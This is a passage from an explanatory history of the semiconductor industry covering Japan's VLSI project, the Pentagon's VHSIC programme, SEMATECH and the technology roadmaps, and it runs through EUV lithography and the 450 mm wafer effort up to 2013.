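Japan organised its chip research around what its computer industry would need. The government was opening the country's computer market to imports, and Japanese companies believed that IBM was preparing a new line of computers with far denser chips, though IBM had cancelled it in 1975. From 1976 to 1980 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran a joint project with five companies that made both computers and chips: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project worked on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the making of chips with tens of thousands of transistors or more. It cost about ¥70 billion, and the government provided around two-fifths.

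About 100 researchers worked in a shared laboratory on problems that all five companies faced, such as lithography and the quality of silicon crystals. The companies developed their products separately. The project also ordered lithography machines from Nikon, a camera maker that later became one of the world's main suppliers of them. The government didn't have to guarantee purchases, because the companies doing the research would use the chips in their own computers.

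Japan's share of world integrated circuit production rose from 18 percent in 1978 to 30 percent in 1985, and press reports credited its companies with 90 percent of the newest generation of DRAM, excluding the memory IBM made for itself. It is difficult to say how much the project contributed to this success, because all the leading Japanese memory makers took part, leaving none for comparison, and they were also investing heavily in their own factories. An influential MIT commission concluded in 1989 that the American chip industry was too fragmented to compete. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) argue instead that no single structure is best, and that an industry leads when its inherited skills and organisation happen to fit the conditions of the time. Large companies that were good at manufacturing fitted a market in which standard memory was the main product.

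American computer makers benefited from cheap Japanese memory, but they had less influence in Washington than the American chipmakers. Slomovic describes how a 1986 trade agreement restricted Japanese production and sales so severely that computer makers struggled to get enough DRAM. IBM was barely affected because it made its own. The chipmakers blamed the shortage on how long the agreement had taken to reach, which they said had given Japanese companies time to drive competitors out.

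### IBM's second source

IBM bought Intel's 8088 processor for its personal computer, launched in 1981, but would not depend on one supplier. So in 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). As with military purchases in the 1960s, the buyer's demand for a second source meant that the supplier had to teach a competitor to make its product. At the end of 1982 IBM also paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel, and the money helped finance new factories.

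Intel declined to license its next major processor, the 80386 of 1985, to AMD. By then other companies were selling computers compatible with IBM's, and customers owned software that ran only on Intel's type of processor. Compaq released a personal computer with the 80386 in 1986, before IBM did. AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. IBM had been able to set conditions when Intel was competing for its order, but it lost much of that power once its customers depended on Intel's design.

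### The Pentagon's VHSIC programme

Meanwhile, American weapons used chips ten or more years behind those in commercial products, and the gap was growing. This lag was the main reason for the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, according to its final report, the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). Commercial chips generally could not meet military specifications, and chipmakers had little interest in making versions that could. In *VLSI with a vengeance* (1980), Larry Sumney, the programme's first director, promised signal processors with several hundred times the speed and computing power of existing chips.

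| Phase | Start | Contractors | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1980 | 9 | Studies of how to meet the targets |
| 1 | May 1981 | 6 | Chips with 1.25-micron features and a 25 MHz clock |
| 2 | Late 1984 | 3 | Chips with 0.5-micron features and a 100 MHz clock |
| 3 | 1980, alongside the others | About 50 at first | Lithography, materials, packaging and design software |

A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and the feature size is the width of the finest lines on the chip. The programme also set a target for density multiplied by speed, measured as logic gates per square centimetre times clock frequency. Phase 1 required 5 × 10¹¹, or 20,000 gates per square centimetre at 25 million ticks a second. Phase 2 required 10¹³, or 100,000 gates per square centimetre at 100 million ticks a second, which was five times the density and four times the speed.

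The budget grew from about $200 million to $918 million. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1985) attributed the increases to the programme's wider scope and found that contractors were significantly late with the first generation.

Texas Instruments, IBM and Motorola took part in the VHSIC programme, but Intel and AMD did not. The Pentagon had told bidders that it preferred makers of defence electronics, who seemed more likely to put the chips into weapons. Commercial firms also disliked the specialised designs, and Intel and AMD cited the risk of severe security restrictions. Congress had placed the technology under the export rules for arms, although most chips with both civilian and military uses came under the looser rules for ordinary trade. In 1986 the Defense Department required contractors to protect unclassified VHSIC information much as they protected classified information. Companies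 that sold more than 90% of their chips to civilians had good reason to keep their best engineers off such work.

Even the Pentagon's VHSIC contractors hoped to sell the technology commercially and keep it from other defence suppliers, who were their rivals. The Pentagon intended them to share it with those suppliers and keep it out of most commercial products. IBM combined its VHSIC work with its own proprietary technology, which the government could not force it to share. Tech Monitor reported that IBM also described its half-micron chips as an important step towards 16-megabit memory.

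The chips reached weapons slowly. By 1988 the F-111D aircraft was the only system receiving circuit boards that used them. Contractors blamed weapons programme managers for avoiding untried parts that cost more than older ones. Slomovic adds that officials had become more cautious since the 1960s, because a failed experiment could bring cost overruns and bad publicity. Weapons also took about ten years to develop, which left few chances to introduce a new chip. The Pentagon had paid for the research without making sure its own purchasing officers would buy the chips.

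Prospects had improved by 1990, when manufacturers were due to start producing a radar processor for the F-16 and an airborne Navy computer, both built with VHSIC technology. The most ambitious chip, from TRW and Motorola, had more than four million transistors, over half of them spares that could replace faulty ones. But according to the programme's own chronology, it was running at 12 MHz in December 1989, well short of 100 MHz.

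Leonard Weisberg, the programme's initial architect and by then a vice president at the contractor Honeywell, estimated that VHSIC brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years. General Electric, which lost its place after the first studies, paid for a similar programme itself and ran about a year behind VHSIC's schedule. This roughly suggests that VHSIC sped up development by a year, though the gain could have been greater if General Electric was trying to keep up with VHSIC. But the Program Office acknowledged that VHSIC's feature sizes were within leading chipmakers' existing plans. On miniaturisation, then, the Pentagon mainly paid to speed up work that commercial customers were already financing.

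The VHSIC programme had more influence on design methods. It produced the VHSIC Hardware Description Language (VHDL), in which engineers describe what a circuit does and how its parts connect. They can then simulate the chip before anyone makes it, generate tests for the finished part, or give the design to another manufacturer. The military wanted this last ability because chips often went out of production while weapons still needed spares. It released VHDL from the arms-export rules in 1984 and required it for new specialised digital chips from 1988. VHDL became an international standard in 1987 and engineers still use it, according to IEEE's *Very high speed integrated circuits*. It was also useful outside the military because chip designers everywhere had to manage growing complexity.

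In 1992 the Advisory Group on Electron Devices, whose contributors included two former directors of the VHSIC programme, credited the programme with getting advanced chips into defence systems sooner, but complained that it had absorbed nearly all of the Pentagon's silicon research money. The group now thought that a separate military technology could not keep up with the commercial one, and recommended buying all but a small fraction of defence chips from commercial production. It accepted that a customer with about a tenth of the market might be unable to steer the industry when its needs differed from everyone else's, but thought the Pentagon could still have considerable influence by paying for long-range research that commercial companies neglected and could also use.

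### Separating design from manufacturing

A cheaper military effort of the 1970s had already worked in roughly this way. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, argue that public research money changed the structure of the chip industry by making it possible to design a chip without owning a factory. At the time, each manufacturer kept its design rules secret, including the minimum width and spacing of wires. A design for one factory was therefore of little use to another, which was a problem for military buyers who wanted more than one supplier.

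Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology whose work the Office of Naval Research funded, had made a chip himself to learn how it was done. He concluded that hand-drawn layouts would not keep up with shrinking transistors. With Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, he wrote a simplified set of rules in which every dimension was a multiple of one basic unit of length. A wire that must be two units wide, for example, is 5 microns wide when the unit is 2.5 microns and 2 microns wide when the unit shrinks to 1. The same drawing can therefore be used in several factories and for several generations of manufacturing process.

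A company called Calma owned the leading file format for chip layouts and refused to share it, so Mead's colleagues created an open one. Conway and Mead taught the method at universities, and students sent in designs over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet created by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. To save money, a factory made many designs on the same wafer. In late 1979 Conway's group collected 124 designs from 11 universities and returned finished chips 29 days later. From 1981 a DARPA-funded service called MOSIS did this routinely, using spare capacity at commercial factories.

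DARPA did not need to outspend commercial customers, because it funded something they could use but that established manufacturers had little reason to provide. Secret rules helped protect those manufacturers from newcomers. Unlike much of VHSIC's work, the results were public, so anyone who wanted to design a chip could use them.

The link between these university projects and a new industry is less certain. CNAS's *Rewire* (2022), from a Washington think tank, argues that the US government played only a supporting role in an industry whose main innovations and firms came from the private sector. In the early 1980s, several American chipmakers already made chips for others as a sideline, but they tended to withdraw the capacity when their own sales rose, and often claimed rights in the customer's design. Mead found that few people in Silicon Valley were interested in a dedicated manufacturing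 service. Officials in Taiwan were more receptive when he presented the idea to them in the winter of 1981–82, after one of his doctoral students had written to them.

Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, credited Mead's writings as the basis for the company, but pointed out that Mead had never proposed a business that made only other companies' chips. Chang had seen engineers at American chipmakers who wanted to start their own firms but could not raise the money for a factory, and he expected them to become his customers. The Taiwanese government, the Dutch electronics company Philips and private investors funded TSMC when there were almost no fabless companies to order from it.

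## Industry roadmaps and the personal computer, 1982–2005

American chipmakers responded to Japan's success in memory by jointly funding some of their research. From 1992 they also published a roadmap, a shared schedule for that research. In the same years the personal computer (PC) overtook the mainframe, and revenue from PC sales came to fund much of the work of shrinking transistors. PC buyers had almost no part in writing the roadmap, but the price they were willing to pay strongly influenced it.

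### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) examines how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads fixed costs such as packaging over more of them, but a chip with too many is likely to contain a defect. The number that minimized cost had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would keep doubling and reach 65,000 in 1975.

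Moore returned to the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) and separated its causes. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components per unit of area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling meant an increase of about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 unexplained. Moore attributed this factor to cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. Little waste remained, so he expected at most another factor of four from reducing it. He therefore predicted that complexity would double only every two years by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled it about every 1.7 years. According to Khan, the slowdown came almost at once.

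Under Dennard's scaling rules of 1974, a transistor's dimensions, voltage and current all fall by the same factor, k. The transistor then uses 1/k² as much power in 1/k² of the area, so the chip's power per unit area stays constant. This let chipmakers keep shrinking transistors for decades without overheating the chip.

This made progress unusually easy to schedule. A planner who knew the dimensions of one generation could calculate those of the next, and could tell a machine maker in 1992 how fine a line its equipment would have to print in 2001, even if nobody yet knew how to build it. Because all the leading companies were shrinking the same kind of transistor, they met the same obstacles at about the same time and could share the cost of removing them. A common date mattered most to equipment makers, who deliver the first versions of a new machine two to three years before chipmakers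 use it in volume production.

### The SRC and SEMATECH

In 1982 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group founded by five chipmakers in 1977, set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) to fund university research. Member companies supplied all the money. Almost all of them considered manufacturing the most important subject, because Japanese factories were producing a higher proportion of good chips, but few American academics worked on it. The SRC called its programme "Manufacturing Sciences" partly to make the subject more appealing to academics. In 1984 it published goals for 1994, including lines 0.25 microns wide and 256-megabit memory chips.

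American companies kept losing ground, and in 1987 fourteen of them founded a larger consortium, SEMATECH. Congress authorised $100 million a year for five years, paid through DARPA. The members disagreed at first about how to use the money. Smaller companies wanted SEMATECH to develop manufacturing processes, while larger ones wanted it to improve American suppliers' equipment. Companies with big military contracts shared DARPA's preference for flexible factories that could make specialised chips.

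SEMATECH eventually concentrated on equipment suppliers. Its members suspected Japanese equipment makers of withholding new machines from American customers for a generation, which would have left the American chipmakers permanently behind. The chipmakers thus got help for their suppliers, although DARPA, which provided the public money, had preferred a different programme.

By 1991 American chipmakers were buying 70 percent of their equipment from American suppliers, whose market share rose from 45 percent in 1990 to 51 percent in 1992. Japan's advantage in yield fell from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991. Khan takes these figures from a 1993 study co-written by William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH. The yield comparison starts two years before SEMATECH existed, so it may include improvements the consortium did not cause.

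By 1993 American companies again had a larger share of the world chip market than Japanese ones. Khan considers SEMATECH only part of the explanation. Japan had gone into recession, and Korean and Taiwanese companies were undercutting its manufacturers. American trade policy had changed, and all but one American DRAM maker had left that business, many for products with higher margins. PCs were also replacing mainframes, which favoured Intel in particular. IBM had chosen Intel's processor for its PC six years before SEMATECH began, so Intel would have gained from the PC's growth even without the consortium. SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers more than it helped chipmakers' sales.

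The companies' recovery also did not extend to factories in the United States, whose share of the world's chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

### The first national roadmaps

The first widely publicised American roadmap came from a government initiative. In April 1991, a federal advisory committee and the White House science office brought together nearly 100 experts to plan MicroTech 2000, an effort to reach 0.12-micron manufacturing by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, recall that people in the industry generally thought the acceleration was technically possible but doubted it was worth the cost. Some industry leaders called for a programme like Apollo. Unlike Apollo, MicroTech 2000 had no customer committed to buying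 the result, and it never took place.

The SIA took over the planning, with Gordon Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas and drew up what became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It covered the next 15 years in steps of three years, the interval between generations of DRAM. It also budgeted the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer at $4.00 in 1992 and $3.50 in 2007, with 35 percent of the total allotted to lithography. A research team could therefore develop a process that worked and still miss its target because the process cost too much.

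The SIA renewed the roadmap in 1994 and invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join it in 1998, which made it the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Khan reports that the first international edition required changes to more than half of the previous figures.

### How a roadmap works

Besides shared targets, a technology roadmap identifies the alternative technologies that might meet them and a common path for research, according to Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) covers the years to 2018 and starts from a standard memory chip. Its basic measure is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal line on a DRAM chip to the next. Each generation multiplies the half-pitch by about 0.7:

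| Year of production | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (nanometres) | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |

Working groups on lithography, wiring, packaging and other subjects then worked out what each date would require. They shared a set of tables, the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003). For a processor made in 2007, the tables specify a transistor gate 25 nanometres long, 33 patterning masks and wafers 300 millimetres across. They also allow no more than 1,395 random faults per square metre of wafer, so that 83 percent of 140-square-millimetre chips will work. Each group tied its requirements to one of the shared figures, so if the committee brought a generation forward by a year, the dependent requirements moved with it.

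The groups then coloured each requirement by how close it was to a solution. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one that a factory could use. Engineers called the point where the tables turned red the "Red Brick Wall". The 2001 edition placed it around 2005 or 2006, and the 2003 edition moved some of the obstacles later, partly because lithographers had a new technique to try. The red entries thus served as a list of unsolved research problems with dates. The roadmap warned readers not to treat the red numbers as targets, and it offered only examples of possible solutions so as not to narrow the search.

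### Effects on research

The roadmap changed how research organisations spent their money. The SRC rearranged its university programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and Khan found that academics often cited problems from the roadmap when seeking grants. The 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was neglecting design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board ordered work on them the following year.

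A target could lead to a particular technology. In 1987, planners for SEMATECH worked out that 0.5-micron chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flat insulation between the layers. SEMATECH therefore concentrated on chemical-mechanical planarisation, which polishes each layer smooth before the next goes on top.

The SRC and SEMATECH belonged to the companies that led the roadmap, so it is not surprising that both organisations followed it. The university researchers are better evidence of the roadmap's influence, although a professor may cite a roadmap to win funding for work already under way. The SRC's reorganisation did at least leave researchers with no obvious place to submit proposals that fell outside the roadmap's chapters.

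This had a drawback. The 1994 edition warned that the industry was doing too little to understand the physical limits of transistors, but listed the need for new kinds of device in a section called "Needs Not Addressed". The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject. Chipmakers were meanwhile closing or redirecting the central laboratories that had done such research, and a study for the SIA and SRC found that industry and government were spending too little on long-term work. In the late 1990s chipmakers, equipment suppliers and the Pentagon financed new university centres where professors would have more freedom to choose their topics. But for most of the next decade the centres still spent their money on CMOS, the existing type of transistor circuit.

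### What PC buyers contributed

The PC market settled on Intel's processors and Microsoft's software, and the two companies' combined revenue grew from $5.1 billion in 1990 to $56.7 billion in 2000. DRAM had previously been the first product made with each new generation of manufacturing technology, but competition to sell the fastest PC processor now pushed some parts of manufacturing ahead even faster. Other chipmakers also benefited because they could buy the machines whose development this competition had funded.

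Chip buyers were nearly absent from the roadmap committees. Of the 936 experts who worked on the 2003 roadmap, 549 came from chipmakers, 181 from suppliers of equipment and materials, 183 from universities, consortia and research institutes, and 23 from "others". Some of the chipmakers, including IBM, also built computers, but PC makers such as Dell and Compaq had no category of their own.

Computer makers had more influence on the SIA's trade policy. Its early campaigns against Japanese pricing failed partly because large chip buyers wanted cheap memory. The SIA then admitted IBM, Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Digital Equipment Corporation, which made chips for their own products. These companies gave the SIA more influence in Washington, but it had to moderate its proposals to keep them as members.

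Customers' demands appear in the roadmap mainly as a limit on price. The ITRS tables assume that PCs and mobile phones will double in performance every two years while their prices stay flat or fall. If the number of functions on a chip doubles every two years at the same price, the cost per function falls by 1 − (1/2)^(1/2), or 29 percent, a year. The ITRS describes this market as the fundamental economic reason for its cost targets.

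Until 1999, chipmakers offered four times as many functions every three years for about 1.4 times the price. Customers increasingly resisted even moderate price rises, so the 1999 roadmap called for twice the functions every two years at a constant price. Both patterns cut the cost per function by roughly 29 percent a year, but the new one ruled out larger chips, because a square centimetre of finished silicon costs about the same from one generation to the next. The 1992 roadmap projected that processors would grow from 250 to 1,250 square millimetres by 2007. In the 2003 edition, even high-performance processors stay at 310 square millimetres through 2018.

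With larger chips ruled out, almost all further improvement had to come from packing transistors more densely. PC buyers thus influenced the direction of research by refusing to pay more, although they did not ask for any particular technology and chipmakers chose the means.

### Was Moore's law self-fulfilling?

The 2003 edition's glossary describes Moore's law as an observation about market demand and the industry's response to it. In his papers, Moore explained the trend mostly by what engineers could do. A third explanation, and the popular one, is that the prediction came true because the industry believed it.

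Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore used his law as a business tool to drive development at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to its schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of everyone's research. In Lécuyer's account, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. If he is right, Intel, as a buyer of equipment, was the most influential customer behind the roadmap.

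The planning meetings offer some support for this. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep up the old pace for another 15 years, but the organisers of the 1994 roadmap could not agree on how much it would slow, so they assumed that it would not. The international committee also set the main targets itself, partly because the working groups tended to be cautious about their own fields. Once a target was published, a company that planned for a slower pace risked falling behind its competitors.

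If belief were enough, however, published targets should generally have come true on time, and they did not:

| Published | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, SRC | 0.25-micron lines by 1994 | 1998 |
| 1989, SRC | 200 MHz processors around 2001 | 2,976 MHz by 2003 |
| 1991, MicroTech 2000 | 0.12-micron manufacturing by 2000 | 0.13 microns in 2002 |
| 1994, national roadmap | 0.18 microns in 2001, 0.13 microns in 2004 | 2000 and 2002 |
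| 2003, international roadmap | 53,207 MHz processors by 2018 | About 5,000 MHz |

The industry reached the 1994 targets early because chipmakers treated the roadmap as a schedule to beat. From 1995 to 2001 feature sizes shrank by about 16 percent a year, compared with the roadmap's assumed 11 percent. Competition delivered about half of the acceleration that MicroTech 2000 had sought, without a government programme. The roadmap seems to have worked as a minimum pace. It assured equipment makers that customers would be ready for their machines, and rivalry pushed chipmakers to move faster than the minimum. It could not help when chips ran into physical limits, as the forecast for clock speeds showed.

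### The clock-speed forecast

The 2003 roadmap projected that the fastest on-chip clocks would rise from 2.98 GHz (2.98 billion ticks a second) in 2003 to 53.2 GHz in 2018, an 18-fold increase, or about 21 percent a year. It raised the forecast for 2016 to 39.7 GHz, from 28.8 GHz in the 2001 edition (as reproduced in Kahng 2002).

Engineers were already departing from Dennard's rules. To compete on speed, processor makers had lowered voltages more slowly than the rules required, which made chips faster but hotter. They could not easily reduce voltages to the required level later, because a transistor that switches on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is supposed to be off. In the 2003 roadmap, the voltage of high-performance chips falls from 1.2 to 0.7 volts by 2018, while the half-pitch shrinks from 100 to 18 nanometres. Dennard's rules would have required a voltage of about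 0.2 volts.

A rough calculation shows how serious the problem was. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately proportional to

N × C × V² × f

Here N is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance of each transistor and its wiring (the charge moved per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. In the roadmap, N doubles every three years, a 32-fold increase by 2018. If C shrinks in proportion to the half-pitch, it falls to 0.18 of its starting value. V² falls to 0.34 of its starting value, and f rises 17.9-fold. Multiplying these gives a 35-fold increase in power, but the same tables allow power only to double, from 149 to 300 watts. Designers could have narrowed the gap by leaving much of the chip idle or running only small parts of it at full speed, but to close it they would have needed to cut power by a factor of about 17.

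Clock speeds levelled off almost as soon as the forecast appeared. In mid-2004 Intel cancelled planned upgrades to its single-core desktop processors and began moving to chips with several processors, or cores. Customers still wanted faster clocks, and Intel had a strong commercial reason to supply them. Transistors continued to shrink, which made room for the extra cores. But a program runs faster on several cores only if programmers can divide its work among them. Some tasks can't be divided, and few programmers knew how to divide the others well. New processors had previously made PC buyers' existing software run faster, but now much of the improvement depended on rewriting that software.

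## Chipmakers as buyers of equipment: EUV lithography and 450 mm wafers, 1997–2017

The roadmap listed which machines chipmakers would need and when, but not who would pay to develop them. From the late 1990s, Intel and a few other chipmakers pressed their suppliers for two very expensive changes: extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns, and machines for 450 mm silicon wafers, which would hold more chips than 300 mm ones. In 2012 three of these chipmakers paid one supplier, ASML, to work on both. Chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume production in 2019, about 14 years later than the roadmap had once called for, but none ever opened a 450 mm factory.

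### Printing with shorter wavelengths

A lithography machine projects a reduced image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Light spreads out as it passes through fine patterns, which blurs details much smaller than its wavelength. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print is about

R = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the mask, the chemicals and the lighting, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so with k at 0.27 they print a half-pitch of about 38 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the same k gives 11 nm even with an aperture of only 0.33. In its *Annual Report 2013*, ASML gave a slightly more cautious figure,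 offering its EUV machines for chips "down to 13 nm and beyond".

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection, so only about 3 percent (0.7^10) is left after ten. Without a very powerful source, each exposure would take too long. In the source that VerWey (2024) describes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, lasers vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each 30 millionths of a metre across. The mask must also be a mirror, and almost free of defects, because the machine copies any flaw in it onto every chip.

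### From American laboratories to ASML

Chipmakers did not ask for EUV at first. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986, the audience doubted that the image was real. The same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from Bell Labs, partly because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns. Researchers at American national laboratories continued anyway. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) traces the technology they used to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Intel became seriously interested in 1992, when its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for the company's own research.

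When the Department of Energy stopped funding EUV work at the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories, Intel paid to keep the teams together. In 1997 it formed a company called EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola. EUV LLC committed $250 million to the laboratories in return for the rights to their EUV inventions. It hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004.

It also needed an equipment maker to build the machine. EUV LLC began negotiating with Nikon, which had half the world market in lithography, while American suppliers had less than a tenth. Critics objected that a Japanese competitor would get technology that American taxpayers had funded, and the US government blocked the deal. Intel then pushed for the Dutch company ASML, which joined in 1999. ASML promised to build an American factory, buy 55 percent of its EUV components from American suppliers and share the results of its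 European research. According to VerWey, the former head of EUV LLC later regretted that excluding Japanese suppliers had prevented real competition. ASML was a capable supplier, but it eventually became the only one available to Intel and every other buyer.

EUV was still uncertain to succeed. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked it fourth among possible successors to DUV, and Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) notes that ASML was also working on a rival electron-beam method. ASML dropped that method in 2001. Meanwhile engineers kept finding ways to make DUV print finer lines, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. Intel nevertheless bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV, and put $20 million into Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources.

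It is hard to say how much Intel's money sped up EUV's development. DARPA estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005. Japan had a publicly supported EUV programme, and Nikon announced prototypes for customers in 2007, only a year after ASML shipped its first. But Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving ASML to finish the work alone. The expected price of a machine had risen from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010.

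### The 2012 co-investment

ASML (2012) announced in July that its largest customers could buy shares in the company if they also helped pay for its research. Intel signed first, TSMC joined on 5 August, and Samsung joined three weeks later, completing the programme.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares (€ million) | Research funding (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about 2,510 | 829 |
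| TSMC | 5% | 838 | 276 |
| Samsung | 3% | 503 | 276 |
| Total | 23% | 3,850 | 1,380 |

The amount given here for Intel's shares is the total minus what the other two companies paid. ASML passed all €3.85 billion from the shares on to its other shareholders. Only the €1.38 billion, spread over 2013 to 2017, went to research, and not all of that was for EUV, so the often-quoted figure of more than €5 billion overstates the programme's investment in EUV. Of Intel's research contribution, €553 million was for 450 mm machines and €277 million for EUV.

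The customers got little control in return. They could vote their shares only in exceptional cases, such as a merger, and could not sell them for two and a half years without ASML's consent. ASML also promised to make the results available to every chipmaker, including those that had paid nothing. The three customers stood to get machines earlier and to share in ASML's profit from selling them those machines. ASML got funding for part of its research, and Intel committed to ordering development and production machines in advance.

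The money did not make EUV work quickly. In early 2013 the light source ran steadily at 40 watts, but production needed 105, a target ASML later raised to 250. ASML bought Cymer in May 2013 to get more control over the problem. In October its leading customers put off their decision on EUV by six to nine months and prepared to use DUV if necessary, according to *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013). The first products made with EUV shipped in 2019, seven years after the co-investment and 22 years after Intel founded EUV LLC. They came from Samsung and TSMC, although Intel had paid the most.

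### Why equipment makers resisted larger wafers

A 450 mm wafer has (450/300)² = 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer but holds about 2.3 times as many chips, because rectangular chips waste proportionally less space at the edge of a larger circle. Many machines process the whole wafer at once, so they would produce far more chips for a modest increase in machine price. *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers* (George, 2009) reports a projection by ISMI, SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary, that each machine would cost 1.3 times as much and produce 2.3 times as many chips. Blank wafers would cost 5.5 times as much, but the cost of processing the silicon for each chip would fall by about 32 percent.

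The same figures are much worse for companies that sell the machines. To make as many chips as before, a factory would need only 43 percent as many machines (1/2.3) and would spend 57 percent as much on them (1.3/2.3). Equipment makers would lose over two-fifths of their sales if output stayed the same, and chipmakers would have to expand capacity by 77 percent to keep those sales level.

Suppliers would also have to redevelop nearly every machine for 450 mm wafers. Ellis (2010), an executive at the equipment makers' trade association SEMI, put the cost at $25 billion. Suppliers' entire research budgets for 2010 totaled $3.1 billion. SEMI had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and George suspected suppliers of inflating their costs to get help from chipmakers, but two outside analysis firms had also estimated $25–30 billion.

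Some machines would gain little from larger wafers. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer. Ellis estimated that these machines would produce only 1.24 times as much. If they also cost 1.3 times as much, the cost per chip at that step would rise by 5 percent. A reply in Semiconductor Digest's *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm* disputed SEMI's estimate, but ASML saw no saving in lithography.

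Suppliers also remembered the move to 300 mm. Chipmakers had paid most of the cost of earlier changes in wafer size, but in the 1990s they persuaded suppliers, who had grown larger, to pay for developing the machines, while chipmakers would pay for testing. The industry chose a launch date of 1998, which was far too early, and three separate groups wrote conflicting standards. Motorola wanted wafers to travel in boxes of 13 and most others wanted 25, so suppliers had to design for both. Then the Asian financial crisis led chipmakers to postpone their orders, and by the time they were ready to buy, the machines were out of date and suppliers had to redesign them. The dot-com crash followed. Development cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm, and suppliers waited more than a decade to earn it back.

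George compared the equipment suppliers' position on 450 mm to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to break an agreement that benefits them all. If every supplier refused to develop 450 mm machines, all of them could go on selling 300 mm ones. But Intel, Samsung, TSMC and a handful of others bought most of the equipment, and a supplier that refused while a rival agreed could lose those customers. George thought the move to 450 mm would eventually benefit the industry by driving out weaker suppliers and making the survivors more profitable.

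### The 450 mm consortium and its end

Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards 450 mm wafers. In 2011 they, IBM and the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries set up the Global 450 Consortium in Albany, New York, to test equipment. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* puts the consortium's budget at about $825 million over five years, of which equipment suppliers provided a little more than half. Suppliers started building machines after what Design & Reuse's *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* calls "some arm twisting from the big chipmakers".

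In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research explains why the company changed its mind about 450 mm wafers. Chiang saw larger wafers as a way for big chipmakers to squeeze out small ones, since suppliers would put their newest technology only on machines for the larger size. TSMC had gained from this at 300 mm, when its rivals were smaller, but by 2013 its rivals were Intel and Samsung. Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000 research engineers to TSMC's 6,000. If each company assigned 3,000 to 450 mm, TSMC would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000 on everything else.

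In March 2013 Chiang put this to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who had publicly promoted 450 mm. Chang held at least ten meetings about it and sent Chiang to the big American equipment makers, all of which opposed the change. That July ASML brought the three chipmakers together in San Francisco. Intel's head of manufacturing urged them to share the cost, Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Chiang announced that TSMC's priority was advanced technology.

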